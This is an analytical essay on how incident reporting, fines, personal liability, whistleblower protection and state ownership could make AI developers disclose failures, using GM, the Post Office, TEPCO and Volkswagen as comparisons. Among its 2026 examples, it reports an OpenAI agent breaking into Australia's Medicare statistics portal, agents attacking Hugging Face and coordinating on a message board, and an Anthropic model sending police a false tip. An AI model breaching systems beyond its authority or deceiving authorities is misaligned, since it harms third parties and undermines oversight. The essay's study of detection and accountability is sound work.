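The officials have treated the duty as unfinished. On 17 October Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, gave the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. On 12 November the task force was still discussing progress on national reporting standards, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports. So the instruction isn't law, and the government can't enforce the instruction itself in court. A developer still has good reasons to obey it, since one of the task force's leaders also runs the Federal Trade Commission, which has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

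### Three months in the Medicare portal case

An incident in Australia shows how much can go wrong without a duty to report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. In June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It broke in before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

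OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of agent runs prompted by Hugging Face. On 10 September, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until a routine check the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate cyber security heard about it nine days after the email.

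Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to give partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI hadn't emailed. The company deserves credit for reporting it.

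If Australia had copied New York's 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due by 15 August, or by 27 August under California's. Either would have saved at least two weeks. But the agent hurt nobody and took no patient data, so the breach would probably not have triggered either state's reporting requirement. Both deadlines also run from when the company finds out, so neither would have shortened the first 54 days. Only a duty to monitor agents while they work, or to search their logs soon afterwards, would have done that. OpenAI is now doing such a search at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and it has told more than 100 organizations worldwide that its agents were involved in incidents affecting them.

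Anthropic had a similar delay. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the company discovered this in late September and told the police in early October, so it took about two months to find the incident and perhaps a week or two to report it.

A duty to report also has to name a recipient who will read the report and knows whom else to tell. OpenAI's email described what the model had done and offered supporting evidence, but it arrived among ordinary bug reports. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI says it would support this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It would be useful for such a system to include a phone line staffed at night.

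### How much of a fine reaches the manager

If a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion sent the authorities a false report, the EU could fine it up to 3% of that turnover, or $1.5 billion, which is about eleven days' turnover. According to Mondaq, the same ceiling applies to misleading answers to the European Commission's requests. California could fine the developer $1 million for each violation, which is about ten and a half minutes' turnover.

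The company pays both fines. If it is worth $1.25 trillion and the executive who approved the report owns $450 million of its shares, he loses about $540,000 in the European case and $360 in the Californian one. In the earlier example, the manager with a $10 million job and a one-in-ten chance of being caught would do better by admitting the problem only if his personal penalty exceeded $40 million.

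A company's market value may fall by more than the fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. Those companies had deceived the people they dealt with. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost only about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. Investors and customers seem to punish a company more for cheating them than for harming third parties. Hugging Face and Services Australia were third parties affected by OpenAI's agents, so for incidents like these the legal penalty may be most of what the company pays.

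A large corporate fine gives the owner a reason to find out what management is reporting, but California's $1 million fine gives it hardly any reason to do so.

### Personal liability for a false statement

Federal law can punish the manager himself. Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, even if the statement was not under oath and the government had no right to demand it. An individual faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

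Although no law requires executives to report under the October instruction, one who sends the task force a false account of an incident risks prison, while one who sends nothing is probably safe. Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact, but in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) a federal appeals court overturned an official's convictions for concealment because he had no legal duty to disclose what he left out. Besides setting a deadline, a binding duty to report would therefore turn silence, which is now lawful, into possible concealment. Section 1001 does not cover reports to California or New York, because it protects only the federal government.

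It is also hard to prove that a particular executive knew a statement was false. Congress tackled that problem in company accounts by making named people sign. Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify that each quarterly and annual report fairly presents its finances. Someone who certifies a report knowing that it is wrong faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the violation is wilful. Section 302 makes the same two people responsible for controls that bring important information to their attention, which at least on paper makes it harder for them to avoid learning about problems.

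Prosecutors may still fail to convict an executive who signed a false report. The first chief executive charged under the act, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005, although all five of his former finance chiefs testified against him. Section 906 also covers only financial reports. Anthropic's executives have to sign now that its shares trade publicly, but a false claim about a model's behaviour would matter only if it made those reports misleading. OpenAI's executives will not have to sign until it lists its shares. A safety version of the rule could require the chief executive to certify the number of control incidents each quarter and make him responsible for the system that counts them.

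Volkswagen's emissions fraud led to penalties for both the company and a manager. The company had fitted diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University measured cars on the road and published the discrepancy in 2014. Volkswagen gave American regulators misleading explanations for more than a year. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned in September 2015, five days after the regulators made the fraud public. In 2017 the company paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had helped to deceive the regulators, received a seven-year prison sentence. Other managers will remember his sentence longer than the fine. But regulators could not punish the deception until someone had measured a car's emissions on the road.

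### Dismissal after discovery

Volkswagen's sequence is typical. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible in 788 enforcement actions for misstated accounts between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, most of them openly fired. Dismissal was more likely where the misconduct had cost shareholders more and where the company was better governed. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against 28%, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

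Some of the 93% would have left anyway, because enforcement can last years. But boards clearly dismiss people whom an authority has identified. The study includes only people who had already been caught, so it cannot show how many managers did the same things undetected.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examines who detected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, the press and industry regulators for 13% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%. Auditors and stock analysts together accounted for 24%. Shareholders, who elect the directors, accounted for 3%.

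So an owner usually dismisses a dishonest manager after someone else has exposed him. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of frauds come to light. If 93% of the managers in those cases lose their jobs, a manager who hides a fraud has roughly a 31% chance of losing his job. If dismissal is the only penalty, he does better by confessing only when the board would dismiss him less than 31% of the time, and few boards would promise that.

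The risk of prison narrows the gap. If everyone among the 28% who faced charges served the average sentence, which overstates the risk, a manager who is caught could expect about 1.2 years in prison. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, he would have to value each year of freedom at about $33 million for prison to replace the $40 million penalty. With a three-in-ten chance, $5.5 million a year is enough.

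Both fraud studies concern financial accounts. Auditors and analysts have nothing comparable to read about AI safety, and no American agency does for AI what industry regulators do in banking or medicine. That leaves victims, the press and employees to expose problems, and they probably matter even more here than in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's sample.

### Employees as sources

In 82% of the cases where one of those employees was publicly named, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having their job substantially changed. The prospect of a financial reward made a difference. In health care, where American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of what it recovers, employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, against 14% elsewhere.

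SB 53 does not reward whistleblowers, but it forbids developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to his dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for such reports and tell their directors about them at least once a quarter. Quarterly updates may be too slow, since the Hugging Face attack took only weeks to develop.

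The protection covers an employee who reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside researchers or journalists. In Europe, a 2019 whistleblower directive has since August 2026 covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports.

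This question of outsiders was central to OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR. OpenAI maintains that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, it said its investigation had also found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed. It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it agreed with the researchers about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

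The researchers' accounts are more specific. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual property, and the three say he removed sensitive details from documents and coordinated his work with executives and board members. Wang says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she still had access from a recruiting task and had asked IT staff to remove it, and that she opened the message by mistake and told the executive at once. All three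 deny leaking to the press.

OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished three people for their candour or for carelessness with its secrets, which a company under constant attack has good reason to guard. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to drop METR. That has not happened, and METR is part of the assessment programme that OpenAI announced in November. But the researchers also wrote in their open letter that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it reportedly dismissed two researchers from its main safety team over alleged leaks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

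This fear changes the manager's calculation as well as the employees'. Suppose ten engineers know about a fault and each independently has a 5% chance of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. If a few dismissals cut each engineer's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one tells falls to just under 10%. For the manager with the $10 million job and an even chance of dismissal if he confesses, the penalty needed to make him confess then rises from about $2.5 million to about $42 million. Management's power to fire staff can therefore undo much of what a legislature achieves by raising penalties.

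Reports carry a similar risk for the company that makes them. As Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, uses an incident count that the company supplied. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian newspaper's summary of a Bloomberg report, says that US task force officials urged agencies on 12 November to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report them. CNA carried an account of the same meeting that mentions legal relief only for operators of critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether developers would benefit.

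American aviation adopted a compromise in the 1970s. Pilots and other staff report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for the mistake, unless it was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. An AI version could encourage developers and their staff to report near-misses by giving them the same protection, while keeping the full penalty for anyone who hides an incident or lies about it.

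Even without new laws, owners could give safety researchers some protection from dismissal. Many listed companies already require the board's audit committee to approve the removal of the head of internal audit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could demand the same power over the dismissal of safety researchers, and could meet with them privately before they lose their jobs.

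## State-owned companies whose owners lacked the facts

A government that took voting shares in AI companies would be both their owner and their regulator, and could use both sets of powers on the same executives. The American, British and Japanese governments have each held both roles at a company with a serious problem to hide. The American government replaced the chief executive of General Motors (GM) while GM's engineers knew about a faulty ignition switch. The British government owned all of the Post Office while the Post Office prosecuted its own branch managers using evidence from a defective computer system. Japan's government took control of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) in 2012, ten years after the company's top executives had resigned over falsified safety records.

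### General Motors

GM needed federal loans to survive the winter of 2008–09. The government did not yet own any shares, but it could refuse the next loan, and in March 2009 the head of its car-industry team told the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign. After GM went through bankruptcy that summer, the Treasury held about 61% of the shares and chose most of the new board. By December that board had pushed out Wagoner's successor, Fritz Henderson.

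The Treasury said it would vote only on directors and major transactions and leave daily management alone, because it wanted to sell its shares quickly and didn't want politicians choosing which factories to close. Its stake fell to about a third when GM returned to the stock market in November 2010. The Treasury sold its last shares on 9 December 2013, at a loss of roughly $10 billion.

Two months later, on 7 February 2014, GM told the government it was recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and similar cars. If a driver's knee knocked the key, or a heavy key ring pulled on it, the ignition could slip out of the "run" position. This shut off the engine and cut power to the air bags, so they did not open in a crash. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had accepted 114 death claims.

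*GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects* (Barajas, 2014) reported that GM admitted it had known of the defect for more than ten years. But few people there knew all the facts. Engineers noticed early on that the key turned too easily, but in 2005 they rejected a fix because they saw stalling as an inconvenience to customers. In 2006 one engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so colleagues who later wondered why newer cars crashed less could not see that the part had changed.

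A lawsuit by the parents of Brooke Melton, a Georgia nurse who died in her Cobalt in 2010, exposed the change. In 2013 an engineer working for their lawyer took apart an old switch and a new one and found the difference. The lawsuit also let her parents compel GM's engineer to answer questions under oath, and he denied approving any change.

The regulator had missed the defect too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires carmakers to send it quarterly reports on deaths, injuries and faults. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), GM sent about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the affected models between 2003 and 2013. Motorists sent more than 9,000 complaints. One motorist enclosed a June 2005 letter to GM, which said that the slightest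 touch on the key would shut the car off. In June 2007 GM sent NHTSA a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash, which concluded that the key had probably slipped and kept the air bags from opening. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file, but neither recorded this conclusion.

The Inspector General blamed poor data, training and supervision. GM had filed similar reports under "engine" and "electrical", and had filed a bulletin to dealers about the switch under "steering". One NHTSA employee initially screened about 330 complaints a day in half his working time, which left less than 45 seconds for each. In November 2007 a panel turned down a proposal to investigate the air bags, partly because its members misunderstood when air bags were supposed to open. The employee assigned to monitor the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over. From 2012 GM sent most of its documents in a newer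 Word format that NHTSA's software could not read, and the staff did not notice until after the recall. NHTSA also had the legal right to inspect carmakers' records and check their reports, but had never used it. Its head of defects investigation said the office relied on the "honor system".

Public ownership cannot have caused mistakes that began before 2009, but it did not correct them. In February 2010, while the Treasury held most of GM's shares, two NHTSA employees reviewed an investigation of another Cobalt crash, and neither reported the results. Later that year a colleague suggested reviving the 2007 proposal, then dropped the idea because complaints were falling. The Treasury had no reason to ask NHTSA about ignition keys, and NHTSA did not realize it had relevant information.

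NHTSA made faster progress once it knew what to ask. It sent GM a compulsory list of questions on 4 March 2014, and GM signed a settlement on 16 May. GM agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report the defect within five working days, plus $7,000 for each day from 4 April until it delivered a written account (NHTSA (2014)). The $35 million fine was a record for NHTSA and equal to about two hours of GM's sales. According to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA and GM Agree to Resolve Timeliness Claims* (2014), GM also had to hand over the full report of its internal investigation and discuss the recommendations with NHTSA every month.

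The settlement did not protect GM or its staff from criminal charges. In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to resolve a federal criminal case. Prosecutors said it had concealed the defect from NHTSA from the spring of 2012 until the recall. The Treasury still owned nearly a third of GM when that period began. Prosecutors charged no individual, so the managers' own penalty (F in the disclosure condition) was zero.

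GM's case also tests the argument that a successor has little reason to hide inherited problems. Four people ran the company between Wagoner's removal and the recall, and two of them, Ed Whitacre and Dan Akerson, came from outside the car industry. But the internal investigation concluded that the facts had not reached the top of the company. Mary Barra took over in January 2014 and announced the recall about three weeks later, after her staff had traced the cause.

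### The Post Office

Most British post offices are small shops whose managers, called subpostmasters, work under contract. The government owned the Post Office through Royal Mail until 2012 and has owned it directly since. It has about as much control as a shareholder can have. Ministers can appoint and dismiss the chair, and an official from UK Government Investments (UKGI), which manages the state's shareholdings, sits on the board.

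From 1999 subpostmasters had to use Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't. The Post Office made them repay the shortfalls, and its own investigators and lawyers prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, about 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted. Some went to prison and some took their own lives.

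Ministers mostly heard the Post Office's version of events. Ed Davey, the minister responsible in 2010, at first refused to meet Alan Bates, who led the subpostmasters' campaign, and later said the Post Office had misled him. In July 2013 Second Sight, forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported that they had so far found no system-wide problem with Horizon, but described two faults that had affected 76 branches. Jo Swinson, by then the minister responsible, told Parliament there was no evidence of system-wide problems.

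A week after that report, a barrister advised the Post Office that Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for Horizon in court, had not disclosed faults he knew about. This put earlier convictions in doubt. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but people convicted in its earlier prosecutions did not get the advice until 2020. Swinson told the public inquiry that nobody had told her about the advice either.

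In 2015 another minister, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, asked the Post Office's new chair, Tim Parker, to look into the complaints. Parker commissioned a review from a senior barrister, Jonathan Swift, who reported in early 2016 and recommended further work on Horizon and past prosecutions. Parker sent the minister a summary but did not show the report to his board, which included a government representative. He told the inquiry that Jane MacLeod, the company's general counsel, had advised him to restrict the report to protect legal privilege. The government had asked a sensible question and could have dismissed Parker the same day, but it did not get the report.

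Journalists and the courts uncovered much more. In May 2009, the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters. Later, 555 subpostmasters sued, and the court made the Post Office and Fujitsu disclose technical records, including a log of known errors that the Post Office at first resisted handing over. In December 2019 the judge found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the subpostmasters.

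The government still relied on voluntary cooperation to get the rest of the facts. The inquiry it set up in September 2020, under the retired judge Wyn Williams, could not compel anybody to give evidence. On 23 April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Ministers were still rejecting demands for a stronger inquiry on 27 April, according to Asian Trader, but agreed to one three weeks later. From 1 June Williams could require witnesses and documents. He had accepted the job believing that "much could be achieved even without those powers", he wrote in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Statement from the Chair, 19 May 2021* (2021).

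The Post Office promised to cooperate fully, Convenience Store reported at the time. But in May 2023 a campaigner used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal document, containing racist descriptions of suspects, that the inquiry had never received. That July the Post Office found so many more documents just before Jenkins was due to give evidence that the inquiry had to postpone his hearings, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *6 and 7 July Hearings postponed following Post Office disclosure failings*. The company was late in giving Williams this evidence while he was investigating how it had withheld evidence from defendants for more than a decade.

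Sir Wyn Williams called the Post Office's disclosure "grossly unsatisfactory" and announced that every future request would carry a formal notice under section 21 of the Inquiries Act, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Sir Wyn gives determination on Post Office disclosure failings*. Anyone who ignores such a notice without a reasonable excuse risks up to 51 weeks in prison. Williams had been able to issue these notices for two years but had mostly relied on requests. Jenkins finally gave evidence in June 2024.

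Even then, Williams had no adequate means of making MacLeod, who lives in Australia and is not British, answer questions. She gave a written statement but refused to be questioned, even by video link. He could still compare her statement with the company's documents from the time. The inquiry was also slow. The government had expected a final report in autumn 2022, but the first volume came out in July 2025. In it, Williams concluded that some senior employees had known, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors.

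The owner could dismiss the company's chair quickly by comparison. In January 2024, weeks after a television drama had made the scandal a national issue, the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, dismissed the Post Office's chair by telephone. He had been in the job for about a year, and the last Horizon prosecutions had taken place almost a decade earlier. By the end of September 2026 the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people, Lloyd reports.

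### TEPCO

TEPCO, which runs the Fukushima Daiichi and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plants, was a private company when its first major scandal broke. In 2000 a former inspector for General Electric (GE) told Japan's industry ministry that TEPCO had covered up cracks in a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. The ministry first asked TEPCO to check. The inspector had also mentioned a wrench lost inside a reactor, and the ministry asked about reactor 1. According to TEPCO's own timeline, the wrench was lost in reactor 3, as GE confirmed in May 2002. The public heard nothing until August 2002, two years after the inspector's first letter.

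Within days TEPCO announced the resignations of its chairman, its president, an executive vice president and two former leaders who still advised it (TEPCO). The new president, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the new chairman were both TEPCO executives. The changes at the top helped some facts come out. The company soon reported more hidden cracks at Fukushima Daiichi and two of its other plants, and confirmed that in 1991 and 1992 staff had faked tests of how airtight a reactor's containment was. NS Energy reported that TEPCO dismissed one employee and punished eight others over those tests. It punished no directors, because the president and chairman had already resigned. TEPCO said at the time that it had found no dishonesty in any other leak test at its nuclear plants.

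For the next four years, TEPCO volunteered little more about its past. In October 2006, a newspaper reported that a different utility had falsified data, according to *Not Again*, an anti-nuclear group's article in Nuke Info Tokyo. In December, after TEPCO had found some falsified cooling-water data, the ministry ordered it to review its old records, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*. Other utilities received similar orders.

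By March 2007 TEPCO had admitted that it failed to record an emergency shutdown in 1992 and that staff faked a pump test that year while government inspectors were at the plant. It also disclosed that an accidental chain reaction in a Fukushima reactor had lasted seven and a half hours in November 1978. Across the industry, electric power companies reported 97 cases of irregularities and concealment at nuclear plants, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations* (2007).

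TEPCO had the same president before and after the order, so a change of leader cannot explain the difference. Katsumata, the president, had good reason to blame his predecessors for old offences when he took over, yet the 1978 accident came out only when the ministry made the company search for past offences. Press attention also played a part, as did the expiry of the three-year limit on punishing most of the offences, which meant the company risked little by admitting them.

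In July 2012, after the Fukushima disaster had left TEPCO unable to pay its debts, the Japanese government invested ¥1 trillion and took just over half the votes, with the right to raise its share above two thirds. It chose a new chairman, filled most of the board with outsiders and placed a ministry official among the senior executives. It was a far more active owner than the US Treasury had been at GM.

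Even so, one important fact took more than three years to emerge. TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" for two months after the disaster in March 2011, and later said it had no standard for using it. In February 2016 it admitted that its own manual had defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of a reactor's core, and that it could have declared one within days by that definition. Staff found the passage while looking into questions from a committee of experts in Niigata, the prefecture where the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant stands. Niigata had no controlling stake in TEPCO, but TEPCO needed its governor's agreement to restart the plant.

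The next lapses involved security at that plant. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. Officials at the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the independent regulator Japan set up after Fukushima, heard quickly, but its commissioners did not learn of it until January 2021. TEPCO then told the regulator that a contractor had damaged some intruder-detection equipment, and in February it reported that similar equipment had failed at 12 places, according to World Nuclear News' *Security lapses impact Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart*. The regulator found that intruders could have entered at 15 places since March 2020, and gave the plant its worst rating for the first time (Nuclear Engineering International).

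On 14 April 2021 the regulator banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. The ban would last until extra inspections confirmed that security had improved, and replacing executives would not end it. The regulator lifted it in December 2023. Throughout the ban, the state wanted the plant running because TEPCO's profits were meant to help pay for the disaster.

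### Whether regulators go easier on public bodies

Japan's regulator was hard on a state-controlled company, but American evidence suggests this may be unusual. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares public and private facilities that do the same work under the same environmental rules. It uses records on 4,111 power plants and hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It adjusts for factors including size, past violations, local incomes, state and year.

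| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | 9% more often | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violations | 20% more often | Yes |
| Water violations that affect health | 14% more | Yes |
| Water testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
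| A fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small. For power plants and hospitals, 9% means that about one more facility in a hundred breaks the rules each year. The widest gap is in testing and reporting violations, which occur when a utility fails to take samples, analyse them properly or report a problem promptly. If public AI companies behaved like public water utilities, they would do worst at testing and reporting, the duty outsiders depend on most.

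Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to politics. A private utility can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. Regulators also have weaker threats against public utilities, because a fine takes money from the people they are supposed to protect, and they can't close a town's only water supply. Public utilities are more likely than private ones to win appeals to courts or legislators.

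Other results are less clear. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that must report under the Clean Air Act, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water utilities concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that its figures roughly agree with theirs. Governments may also end up owning the plants that are hardest to run. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows about every violation, which was far from true at GM and TEPCO.

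If the US government took stakes in AI companies, it would have a financial reason to be lenient with them. A 5% stake in a developer worth $1.25 trillion is worth $62.5 billion, so if an official exposed a fault and the shares fell by 5%, the government would lose about $3 billion. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority could ignore that kind of loss partly because it was independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the president's AI task force, would not have that independence.

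### Cases chosen with hindsight

GM, the Post Office and TEPCO are famous because serious failures became public. When an owner asks a good question, learns of a fault and has it fixed, there is usually no scandal or inquiry to record it, so these cases cannot show how often owners find out in time. Adding more scandals would not help. Volkswagen, for example, would fit well, because the German state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of its votes and two seats on its supervisory board during the emissions fraud, but it is also a case we know about because the wrongdoing was exposed.

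Measuring how often owners discover serious hidden faults would require a list of companies with such faults, compiled without regard to how the faults came to light. No such list exists for state-owned companies. Private owners may do no better than governments, since shareholders detected very few of the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied.

The three cases also do not show what a determined owner could achieve. The Treasury had decided in advance not to interfere at GM, and British ministers for years treated Horizon as a matter for the Post Office's managers. Japan's government was more active, but by 2012 it needed TEPCO to survive and to restart its reactors, which gave it reasons not to investigate too closely.

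Owners have sometimes obtained safety information by asking for it. In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The Church of England's pension board and the ethics council of Sweden's public pension funds then led a group of investors who wrote to more than 700 mining and energy companies. They asked each company to publish the location, height, age and construction of all its mining-waste dams, and whether each dam had ever had stability problems. No law required the companies to reply, and many did not, but most of the largest did. The replies covered about 1,700 dams, and the companies reported past stability problems at roughly one in ten.

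The investors were in a stronger position than the owners of GM or the Post Office. After the disaster they knew what to ask, and they put the same questions to every company, so a refusal stood out. Dams also appear in satellite pictures, which made it risky for a company to leave one off its list. The investors could not use the pictures to check the answers about stability, so they had to take the companies' word for those.

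## Whether one power can replace the other

The mining investors got useful answers because they knew what to ask and could partly check the replies. Few owners of an AI company could do either, so they would depend more on their control of people and money. The table compares those powers with a regulator's.

| Power | What triggers it | How fast it works | Evidence it yields | Who pays | What it cannot reach |
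| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissing directors or executives | Any reason, if the owner has the votes | Same day for a sole owner, up to a year for scattered shareholders | None directly, though a successor may admit inherited faults | The person dismissed | Faults the owner has not heard of |
| Withholding capital | The next instalment or funding round | Months | Any report the contract requires | The company and its shareholders | A company with enough cash |
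| Setting pay | A contract or yearly review | A year or more | Reports of faults, if pay rewards them | The executive who forfeits pay | Faults that staff do not recognize |
| Demanding documents and testimony | Mild suspicion | Weeks, or years if the company resists | Existing records, sworn answers | The company if it refuses, individuals if they lie | Lost records and tests nobody ran |
| Examining on site | A schedule or the examiner's choice | At once, if examiners are already there | Records they choose, interviews, new tests | The company and, in banking, its executives | Dangers the examiner does not recognize |
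| Requiring reports | An event the law defines | From one to 15 days after discovery, under American state laws | The company's own account | Mostly the company | Incidents nobody noticed or the law leaves out |

### The case for relying on the owner

An owner with a majority of the votes, a competent board and no plan to sell could argue that it doesn't need a regulator's powers. It can step in the same day, without showing that anyone has broken a law. It can slow a training run or move engineers from products to security before anyone gets hurt. It can also order management to open its files, and can dismiss anyone who refuses.

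Someone with the power to dismiss managers can sometimes get information without a subpoena. Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987, made safety his first priority and required managers to tell him quickly about serious injuries. At the 1996 shareholders' meeting, a Benedictine nun said that fumes were making workers ill at an Alcoa factory in Mexico. O'Neill had the complaint investigated, learned that managers had known of the cases and not told headquarters, and dismissed the executive in charge. But his reporting rule had not revealed the cases, and he learned of them because someone outside the chain of command spoke up in public.

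An owner has an advantage over a regulator in not needing a legal trigger to act. In July 2026, OpenAI's foundation could have had the ExploitGym test stopped without first determining whether an unreleased research model falls under Europe's AI Act or whether an agents' message board counts as an incident in California. The advantage is smaller for obtaining information, since American courts let an agency demand records on very little suspicion.

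An owner can also act faster than a regulator. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The FTC could not have forced OpenAI to do anything in those four days, because a company has 20 days to petition against a demand. A director could have stopped the tests with a phone call. But an owner can act quickly only after somebody tells it there is a problem, and the agents had been using their message board since around 26 May.

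The owner's best argument is that it can change a company's priorities without knowing about any particular fault. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security for months before the break-in, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. An owner who knew only that the company was in a hurry could have told it to slow down, but would have had difficulty finding out whether anyone obeyed. If the directors had ordered management to keep cyber tests off the open internet, the staff could have sincerely replied that the sandboxes already did so.

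### Orders that the suspects carry out

When an owner orders a company to open its files, the people who keep them decide what the owner sees and can leave out what they want to hide. If the owner dismisses them, their successors start with the same records and usually the same staff. At General Motors, three chief executives served and left between Rick Wagoner's removal and the recall of cars with a faulty ignition switch.

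A manager who lies often risks losing more than his job, contrary to another claim made by critics of relying on owners. In November 2019 the board of McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a relationship with an employee. He told the board's investigators that there had been no others, and left with a large severance package. The following July an anonymous tip led the company to search its email servers, where it found evidence of relationships with three more employees. It sued him, and in December 2021 he returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million.

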